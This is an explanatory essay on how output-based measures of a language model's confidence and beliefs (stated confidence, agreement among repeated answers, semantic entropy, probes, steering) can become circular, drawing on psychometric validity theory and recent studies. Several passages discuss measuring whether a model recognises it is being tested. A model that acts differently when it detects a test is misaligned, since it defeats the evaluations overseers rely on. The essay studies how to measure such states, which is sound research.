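# Circularity in measuring a model's internal states through its own generated outputs

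## How a measure of a model's internal state can become circular

Researchers want to know what a large language model treats as true, how sure it is of an answer, and whether it has recognised that somebody is testing it. Conditions like these, if a model has them, are its internal states, and they matter because they presumably influence what the model does next. The easiest evidence to collect about them is the text the model generates. Researchers count how often a model repeats an answer (self-consistency), ask it for a confidence figure (verbalized confidence), have it rate its own condition, or let it revise a passage and take the revision as a sign of what it perceives (a self-rewrite). These are all output-based measures. Such a measure becomes circular when the evidence for it depends on the measure itself or comes from the same source, so that the evidence would look good whether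 or not the measure worked.

Suppose a user asks a model when the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers 1869. The user then asks how sure it is, and the model outputs "95%". What has the user learned about the model's internal state?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indications, such as digits on a display, from measurement outcomes, which are claims about the object. Inferring an outcome from an indication requires assumptions about how the instrument works. When a model says it is "95%" confident, that number is an indication, and a user who treats it as a measurement assumes that it varies with something inside the model. There is reason to doubt that it varies very much. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, collected confidence figures from six models on three datasets. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three most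 frequent values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of the answers. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results on a score for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The scale is part of the question, so "95%" partly reflects how the user asked.

### Four ways of getting at a state

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a language model as a system that developers optimise to predict the next word in a sequence. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary. Software then draws (samples) one of them, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. This process produces "95" in the same way as "1869", and a second run may give a different figure.

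A model turns input text into output probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Any state that affects the output must leave some trace in the activations. An output-based measure uses only generated text or answer probabilities, not the activations.

A probe measures a property directly from a model's activations. To build one for test recognition, a researcher records activations while the model processes texts from tests and texts from ordinary use, then fits a simple classifier to tell the two apart. High accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, cautions that the probe may have picked up a feature that merely accompanies the target, and that later layers may never use the property. Activations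 also have so many dimensions that chance correlations are easy to find, a risk that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats as considerable. Probes therefore provide a different kind of evidence from self-reports, but they have their own sources of error and are poorly suited to settling the question alone.

Steering means changing a model's activations and observing the effect on its output. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, uses a common method. The researchers average the activations over examples of each of two concepts, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. If a model given a picture of one concept then writes a caption about the other, the vector has a causal effect on the output. *Representation Without Control*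 (2026) describes probing and steering together as a stricter test than either alone, since a probe can detect a state that has no effect on the output. However, the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, strength, prompts and architecture, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), and a vector may activate an unintended feature that correlates with the intended one.

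Finally, a behavioural test measures what the model does when the state should affect its actions. For instance, a model with low confidence in a sum should be more likely to use a calculator when one is available. Behaviour is also output, but it does not answer a question about the state, which removes one obvious way for the model to produce the expected result by imitation.

### Why the output can move while the state stays put

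In a simple causal picture, three things influence a model's output: its internal state, the question and trained habit. The question's influence includes its wording, its scale and whatever comes before it in the conversation. Trained habit is the model's tendency to answer questions of this sort in a certain way regardless of its state. Sampling also adds some randomness.

Language models' reports about themselves depend heavily on habits learned in training, because training text is full of people describing their feelings and doubts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to discount first-person reports, and notes that the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. It also discusses an experiment in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts partly lowered them again.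 These results don't establish that the prompts changed an inner state which the questionnaires then measured. A model that had only learned which words go with anxious text could produce the same scores, because the prompt can affect the answers directly.

If a model reports mostly out of habit, its state may also change while the report stays the same. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), experimenters put emotion states directly into the models' activations, but these states added little to what the models reported.

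The psychometrician Denny Borsboom, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. This requires more than a correlation. A hard question might lower a model's real confidence and separately trigger a habit of hedging on questions that look hard. Confidence and hedging would then be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

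### Validity when there is no answer key

Psychologists worked on this problem long before language models existed. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) gave the classic account of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property that its users say it captures. Researchers ordinarily validate a test by comparing it with a criterion, such as later job performance for a hiring test. Cronbach and Meehl were interested in attributes that have no fully adequate criterion. They imagine researchers checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings. The test misses one patient whom the psychiatrist calls rigid, but the psychiatrist was swayed by seeing the patient lean over to straighten a desk blotter. That rating is not obviously more trustworthy than the test, and the problem is similar when a probe of a model's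 internal state disagrees with the model's self-rating.

Cronbach and Meehl propose spelling out a network of expected relations around the construct, some of them observable, and checking how many hold. A test of proneness to anxiety should correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with how much a painful electric shock impairs people's thinking, and it should be largely unrelated to social class. A failed prediction is evidence against the test or against the theory of the construct. Agreement among a test's own items is weak evidence of validity unless the theory predicts it, and they add that high internal consistency may even lower validity. They also describe a reasoning test whose scores depended strongly on a tendency to tick "probably true" over "certainly true", regardless of the item's content. Models that favour a few round numbers when reporting confidence show a similar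 bias.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that every test combines a trait with a method, and that scores depend on both. They therefore propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and examining all the correlations together. Measures have convergent validity if different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate too highly with measures of something else.

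| | Confidence, self-rating | Test recognition, self-rating | Confidence, probe | Test recognition, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence, self-rating** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Test recognition, self-rating** | 0.65 | (0.88) | | |
| **Confidence, probe** | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.92) | |
| **Test recognition, probe** | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.91) |

Self-rating and probe agree at 0.35 about confidence and at 0.30 about test recognition. That is some convergence, and both values beat the 0.15 and 0.12 that appear where trait and method both differ. But they fall well short of 0.65, the correlation between two self-ratings of different traits. A researcher who had only the self-ratings might announce that models grow more confident when they recognise a test. Across methods the same relation shrinks to 0.15 or 0.12, which suggests that most of the 0.65 comes from the rating format. (Campbell and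 Fiske also ask that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern under every method, a check that needs at least three traits.)

Real data can look worse than this. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while two methods of measuring courtesy correlated at only 0.13. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) found a milder version of this result when it applied these criteria to language models that play human users with set personalities. On the main dataset, 99% of 360 tests showed significant convergence and would have passed a check for that alone, but only 68% met all three criteria that the study used.

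*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports how often AI researchers make such checks. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. They found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most articles defined what they measured, but close to half of those definitions were contested. A model's beliefs are harder to measure than its mathematical ability, because a mathematics benchmark has correct answers and no one has a list of correct answers for what a model believes. Yet even with benchmarks, Kearns found that standard statistical methods for extracting a general "capability" from many scores tend to recover the model's size instead.

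### The thermometer problem

To show that a measure tracks a state, one seems to need the state's true value already. Physics once had the same difficulty with temperature. NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a 2004 book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describe what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. We want to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but cannot observe it, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, but to test that law we would have to know X.

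Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, all set to agree at 0 and 100 degrees, read 50, 44 and 26 in the same conditions. Nobody could tell from these readings alone which thermometer was right.

In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing thermometers for consistency, a weaker requirement than accuracy. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed because those made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, by more than six degrees when an air thermometer read 350. Air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. Chang's general answer is epistemic iteration, in which researchers start from an imperfect standard, such as the feeling of hot and cold, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one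 to correct the first. The NYU notes repeat his comparison to scratched glasses, through which the wearer can still see the scratches.

Some circularity is harmless. A researcher can use a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand with heat, even though the thermometer relies on expansion, as long as its readings agree with those of an instrument that doesn't.

The correction was possible because the instruments went wrong in different ways. If every glassblower had used the same glass, the mercury thermometers would have agreed with one another and passed Regnault's test despite their error. Two output-based measures taken from one model are in roughly that position. They share the same weights and training, and often the same wording, so their agreement is weak evidence until a measure built differently agrees with them.

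### Common method variance, reactivity and criterion contamination

The circle can close in at least three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Common method variance is agreement between two measures that comes from their shared method rather than from the property being measured. For example, if a model gives high numbers on every scale, its ratings of its confidence and its calm will agree. In research on people the effect is often large. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023), in *Common Method Bias*, average seven analyses of earlier data and attribute 24% of the variation in scores to method and 41% to the trait. Other psychologists consider the danger exaggerated, and a shared method can also hide a real relation. These percentages describe human questionnaires and do not carry over to models, but the remedy does, which is to take the second measure from a different source.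 *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human raters as its main standard because models that judge other models may share their biases.

Reactivity is a change in the state caused by the act of measuring it. For example, a researcher asks a model how focused it is, and the question itself shifts the activations that the researcher meant to measure. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, review evidence that confidence ratings, thinking aloud and predictions of one's own learning can all alter people's performance. In an experiment for Double and Birney's *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), putting the word "confident" into an otherwise irrelevant rating question was enough to produce the effect, while confidence ratings without the word did not produce it. A question affects a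 language model more directly, because it becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next activations. The report may describe the resulting state accurately, but the measurement is still circular because the question helped to create that state. A probe reading taken after the question would then confirm the report, and *Don't Ask* (2026) points out that the few earlier comparisons of self-reports with an internal measure took their readings at that point. The question may also change only the report, and not the state. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, on surveys that put the same questions to people many times, treats this as a separate problem, which in the causal picture is the arrow from the question straight to the output.

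Criterion contamination occurs when the standard used to check a measure comes from the measure itself or from its source. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after seeing the employee's excellent test score. The rating then seems to confirm the test, but the score may have influenced it. The same problem arises when a researcher trains a probe on a model's stated confidence and then cites the probe's agreement with stated confidence as proof that the model reports its internal state. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because the researcher needs labels from a source other than the model's stated confidence.

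### Scores, and what they are scores of

Most of the evidence about these measures is reported as one of two statistics. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly, with stated confidence of 95, 90 and 80, and two wrongly, with 90 and 70. Of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in four, the lower in one, and the same in one, which counts as half. AUROC is therefore 4.5/6, or 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, lowering every figure by 30 points would leave it unchanged, but would considerably change calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

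Rank correlation applies the same idea to two sets of numbers. The researcher replaces each value with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). If there are no ties, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of cases and d is the difference between a case's two ranks. If a probe and a self-rating rank four answers identically except that the middle two are swapped, the correlation is 0.8.

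Neither statistic shows what the score measures. The 0.75 above shows that stated confidence predicts correctness to some extent, which is useful to anyone deciding which answers to double-check. But a model could do as well without consulting any state of belief if it had learned to output "95" for familiar-looking questions and "70" for obscure ones. And if a model outputs "95%" in twenty runs out of twenty, that is strong evidence that the next user will see "95%" too. Campbell and Fiske made a similar point about people when they noted that a habit of answering that spoils one tester's measure may be the trait another tester wants to study. A company that needs to know what its chatbot will tell customers about its own certainty can use the number as it is, but using it to find out whether the model believes its answer also requires showing that the number changes when the belief does.

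## Agreement among repeated answers as a sign of confidence

A user who doubts a model's claim to be 95% sure of an answer can ask the original question ten times. If the model dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1869 every time, it seems sure of the answer, and if it gives four different years, it seems to be guessing. The question doesn't mention confidence, so the way the model has learned to talk about confidence doesn't affect the result. But the evidence still consists only of the model's own answers, and whatever makes one answer wrong may make all ten wrong in the same way.

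### From majority vote to confidence score

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way to get better answers. They had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 attempts at each question, and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do, so a vote should filter out mistakes. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of attempts behind the winning answer correlated highly with accuracy, and they proposed treating a low share as a sign of low confidence.

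To compute the share, a researcher samples K answers, groups those that match, and divides the size of the largest group by K:

C = n_max / K

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's confidence on a question as the probability of its most likely answer. It estimates that probability from the agreement among 20 sampled answers.

Matching is simple when the answers are letters or numbers. With free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer, and *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. The software samples K answers, and a separate language model compares them in pairs. If each of two answers implies the other, given the question, they go into the same group. The software then takes the share p_c of the samples in each group c and computes the entropy:

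SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

If nine answers share one meaning and the tenth has another, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). A fuller version of the formula also uses the probability of each answer's exact wording and gives similar results.

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Largest share | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
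| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| ten different meanings | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Unlike the share of the most common answer, entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. Ten identical answers have zero entropy whether they are right or wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Its AUROC for picking out wrong answers averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. They limit their claim to confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

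### Many samples from one distribution

Both scores directly measure the spread of the distribution from which the software draws the answers. As K grows, the largest share approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer, and that answer may be false.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. Taking more samples then makes the majority vote more stable but less accurate. A single sample is right 40% of the time, the majority of 11 samples 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples about 2% of the time.

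Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote over 64 samples did worse than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on some questions. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% for random guessing. Llama did worse on these questions than on those with low agreement. Bahuguna found no mechanism that explains this and leaves it as an open problem.

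### When the same wrong answer keeps coming back

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest test of agreement as a confidence score. In a graduate course, 53 participants ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano, on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew 50 samples per question in each run, for a total of 265,000. Ding compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

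GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA-Diamond and the weakest correlation. In 77% of its results, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Overall, 52% of its majority answers were wrong, so high agreement was a very weak sign that an answer was correct. Agreement was more informative for GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, with 28% of high-agreement answers wrong compared with 42% overall.

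These figures warrant caution because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used, and a few of the benchmark's official answers may be wrong. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions, and GPT-4.1 again showed more agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82) at the same accuracy.

A wrong answer can win by a wide margin for two reasons. The model may favor that answer on that question, so that independent samples often produce it, or the samples in a run may agree with each other more than independent samples would. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to estimate how much the first reason explains. For each question, they estimated the model's leaning from other runs, simulated independent draws from it, and compared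 the agreement in simulated and real runs where the majority was wrong. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weights models, which they sampled themselves with a fixed prompt, it reproduced essentially all of it. The remainder for GPT-4.1 could come from the model or from the participants' different prompts, and the data cannot separate the two. In either case, the model's leaning on each question is enough to explain most of the agreement on multiple-choice questions, and fifty samples estimate that leaning well but don't show where it came from.

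Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, study the extreme case, which they call a self-consistent error. They sample 15 answers to each question and count an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing as that answer. On a set of science questions, semantic entropy separated Llama-3.1-8B's right answers from its inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The definition nearly guarantees this second result, because errors selected for showing no variation will score as maximally confident.

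Two other findings by Tan and colleagues could have come out differently. Across nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors. Probes also did worse on self-consistent errors. For the same model and questions, the score of a probe trained on labelled right and wrong answers fell from 0.92 to 0.79. A score of 0.79 still means that the activations contained some information that the repeated answers did not.

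### Does reasoning make errors more uniform?

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied how this affects their errors using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so differences in size or training data can't explain a difference in errors between modes. Each model answered every question in five benchmarks eight times per mode.

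The outcome measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this is

Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With five wrong answers, four of them the same, the value is 12/20, or 0.6. Switching reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On one mathematics benchmark, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. A model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and the ones it still gets wrong may be unusual, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough data.

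But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. This left fewer questions for voting to get wrong, and on the main mathematics benchmark voting captured about the same fraction of the available improvement with and without reasoning. Althoubi proposes the concentration of errors as the missing mechanism behind Bahuguna's results. It can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's two models had no separate reasoning mode and agreement among their answers was still misleading.

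### Rewording the question and asking a second company's model

Resampling repeats the same question, so an obvious improvement is to vary it. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. Their subject was evaluation without answer keys, where companies accept an AI system's answers, or its verdicts on other systems' work, because the answers are consistent. They changed each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrase, translation and a new order of options, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, so they did not depend on one particular wording, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

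Another option is to require agreement between models from different companies, on the theory that they will make different mistakes. In a small check on 46 GPQA-Diamond questions, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected from their general preferences among options. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. For Claude Opus 4.7 the rate was 50%, compared with an expected 27%, but that difference could be chance because it comes from only 12 questions.

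Zhang, Gondara and Novikova likewise found 159 questions on which both of their models were consistently wrong. Independent errors would have produced about 45. Some of that excess would arise without a shared misconception, because some questions are hard for every model. Ding's comparison avoids this problem because it includes only questions that both models got wrong.

The evidence from free-text questions is more encouraging. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. An open question allows many more wrong answers than the three in a four-option test, so two models are less likely to give the same one. Tan and colleagues also had a second model process the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with the original one raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent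 errors from 0.79 to 0.87. A second company's model can therefore catch errors that resampling misses, but its agreement is not independent confirmation. Extra signals from the same model seem to help less. Althoubi weighted the votes by signals such as answer probability, length and hedging words, and no weighting significantly beat a plain majority vote in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

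### Agreement still predicts correctness

Agreement is still useful for identifying answers that are likely to be wrong. In the finance study, answers with low consistency had 8.2 times the odds of being wrong. Keeping only answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 retained 90% of them and reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Ni and colleagues found that agreement tracked correctness better than token probabilities or stated confidence when they used each without further training. In Althoubi's experiment, the AUROC of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.96 for the two Qwen3 models and was slightly lower with reasoning on than off.

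Multiple-choice tests also account for some of the weak results, because a model can guess correctly and no measure based on its outputs can distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. Althoubi calculates the effect for Gemma-3-12B, which answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond correctly. If the model either knows an answer or picks one of four options at random, it knows 18% of the answers, and 53% of its correct answers are luck. A perfect measure of what the model knows would then reach an AUROC of only 0.735, so the observed 0.605 is closer to the best possible score than it looks.

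Agreement can also help decide how many samples to draw. On Ding's data, a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree used 60% fewer samples for the same error rate. The rule works even when the agreed answer is wrong, because further samples would mostly have repeated it.

Inferring correctness from agreement requires assuming, as Wang and colleagues did, that wrong answers scatter more than right ones. This holds often enough that agreement predicts correctness better than chance in most settings, and anyone with a few hundred labelled questions can check it for their own use. On hard questions the assumption can fail badly, as it did for Llama-3-8B.

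### From agreement to belief

Inferring belief from agreement requires a different assumption, that the answers agree because the model has settled on their content. A model could also repeat an answer for other reasons. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA-Diamond questions and sampled again. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across the different orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Some of their apparent confidence was therefore a preference about letters. Position cannot explain all repeated errors, though, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often kept the same wrong answer when the options moved.

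Agreement also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Suppose a model can give two one-word answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the software squares these numbers and rescales them to 0.69 and 0.31, and at temperature 0 it always picks the first answer. The expected share of samples giving the first answer rises from 0.6 to 1, although nothing inside the model has changed. Ding's participants sampled at 1.0, Bahuguna at 0.7 and Tan and colleagues at 0.5, so an agreement score of 0.8 does not mean the same thing in each study.

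It is also unclear which state the score would measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, Bahuguna recorded how strongly the model favoured the option letter it produced over the next-best letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the median ratio was at least 700 million to one. By the time the model reached its answer, it was almost certain to produce that letter, even though another sample of the same question was almost certain to produce a different one. The answers vary because the reasoning that precedes them differs from sample to sample. Agreement measures how often these lines of reasoning reach the same answer, which need not correspond to how confident the model is in any one of them. If confidence is defined as the probability of the most likely answer, as Ni and colleagues define it, then agreement measures confidence by definition, and no experiment could show that it does.

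Nearly all the evidence for agreement as a measure compares it with an answer key. This isn't circular, because the key comes from outside the model, but it tests correctness rather than belief. If a model firmly believed a common misconception, it would give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement would then measure its belief very well, but a test against the answer key would count this as a failure. The AUROC of 0.46 for self-consistent errors is a problem for detecting mistakes, but it has no clear bearing on whether the model believes what it repeats. Errors that persist across paraphrase and translation resemble beliefs more than errors that depend on the order of the options do, but a learned association between a topic and an answer could also persist. None of these studies tried to distinguish belief from association by changing what the model treats as true and checking whether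 agreement changed with it.

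## Asking a model how sure it is

Researchers can also ask a model directly how confident it is, instead of inferring this from repeated answers. This adds a line to the prompt and works even with models whose probabilities and activations only their developers can see. In some studies the stated confidence hardly varies between questions, while in others it detects errors better than repeated answers do. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked and what they compared the replies with.

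### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, either along with the answer or in a follow-up question. Another is to have it choose from a set of ordered labels. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Labels avoid the bias toward round numbers, but somebody has to decide what probability each label stands for.

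In a third format, P(True), the researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. If the output probabilities are available, the score is the probability of "True". The proposed answer does not have to be the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes prompts that put the same multiple-choice answer either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message. If a model is more confident in the first case, as the title suggests, the score depends partly on who gave the answer.

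In the fourth format, the model chooses whether to answer or pass under stated scoring, for instance one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If p is the probability of being right, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so it beats passing only when p is above two-thirds. The model never has to express its confidence, so this format is close to a behavioural test. However, the choice also depends on how the model handles the scoring rule.

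### Three formats, one set of questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared confidence expressed as a percentage, as one of five labels and through the answer-or-pass choice just described. They pre-registered their audit, committing to hypotheses and pass marks before seeing the results. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. These included two versions of the largest size, a base model trained only to continue text and an "instruct" model trained further to follow instructions.

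Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets. Three sets tested factual recall, using questions on popular subjects, questions on obscure subjects, and deliberately difficult short questions. The other three tested mathematics, from grade-school to hard competition problems. If the formats all measured one stable property, they should rank the answers similarly, so the researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats.

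None of the correlations came close to 0.60. The correlation was 0.13 between percentages and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between percentages and the choice to answer. A choice with two values can't correlate perfectly with a 101-point scale, so 0.60 was a hard target to reach for two of the pairs, but the last correlation was slightly negative when it should have been positive.

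The percentages also varied little, which left little to correlate with. Of the 15,000, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 26.8% of those cases the model passed instead of answering, even though a model that is 90% sure should expect to gain 0.7 points by answering. Unless the models ignored or misapplied the scoring rule, the percentage and the choice in those cases can't both have come from the same estimate of being right.

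### Circular labels and borrowed targets

The analysis needed a number for each of the five labels, which ran from "certain" to "no idea". Initially, each label's number was the observed accuracy of the answers that carried it. If answers marked "certain" were right 40% of the time, "certain" counted as 0.40. Labels scored this way always match accuracy, however the model assigns them, which is a pure case of criterion contamination. Ghosh and colleagues, who call the original values circular, replaced them with a fixed scale that does not use the answer key.

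The audit also trained probes on targets derived from the model's own answers. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers, computed their semantic entropy, and marked the question as inconsistent if the entropy was above the median for that model and task. The probe was trained to predict this mark from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generated anything. The probe therefore predicts whether the model's answers will disagree, not whether they will be right.

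The probe scores and the agreement scores correlated moderately in most combinations of model and task. This correlation isn't independent confirmation, because the probe learned from labels based on agreement. A worse fault in an earlier version of the software was that it kept recording activations while the model generated its answer, so generated text leaked into the activations meant for the probe's predictions. The researchers fixed this and added a test for it.

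Stated confidence and the probe's scores had a correlation of only 0.09 across the whole audit. When the researchers adjusted both scores to match accuracy within each combination of model and task, the correlation rose to 0.83. This higher figure is not strong evidence that the two methods measure the same state, because the adjustment raises both scores where the questions are easy and lowers them where they are hard. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the 0.83 to these differences in difficulty.

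One hypothesis was that the probes would start to work at an earlier layer for factual recall than for reasoning. The planned test, at five depths, supported this only narrowly. After seeing those results, the researchers designed a finer test at 21 depths, which supported the hypothesis more clearly. On average, probes first succeeded about 7% of the way through the layers for recall and 28% for reasoning.

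But a much simpler classifier did about as well using only the words of the question, with more weight on rare ones (TF-IDF). At the layer where the probes first succeeded, this classifier beat them in 12 of 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 for recall. For the 7B instruct model on popular subjects, its AUROC was 0.84, against 0.80 for the probe. The probes' early success may only reflect that certain topics tend to produce scattered answers. Probes at deeper layers did beat the classifier, but the audit kept only the combinations where they did.

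### Calibrated and useless

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 28 right. If it reports 28% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user find the 28 right answers. Now suppose it reports 50% on half of the questions and 6% on the other half, and gets 25 right in the first half and 3 in the second. It is still perfectly calibrated, but the user can now see which answers are more likely to be right.

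The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), separates the two cases. The constant report scores 0.28 × 0.72, or 0.202. The varied report scores 0.153, and lower is better. If the researcher groups answers by stated confidence, the score splits into three parts:

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

Here n_k of the N answers fall in group k, f_k is their stated confidence, a_k is their accuracy, and a is the overall accuracy. The first sum, reliability, measures miscalibration and is zero for both models in the example. The second sum, resolution, measures how far the groups differ in accuracy. It is zero for the constant report and 0.22², or 0.048, for the varied one. This difference in resolution accounts for the whole difference in score. The last term depends only on overall accuracy.

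The audit had all three signals for 842 test questions, and the models got 28% of them right. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across 15 confidence bands.

| Signal | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
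| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

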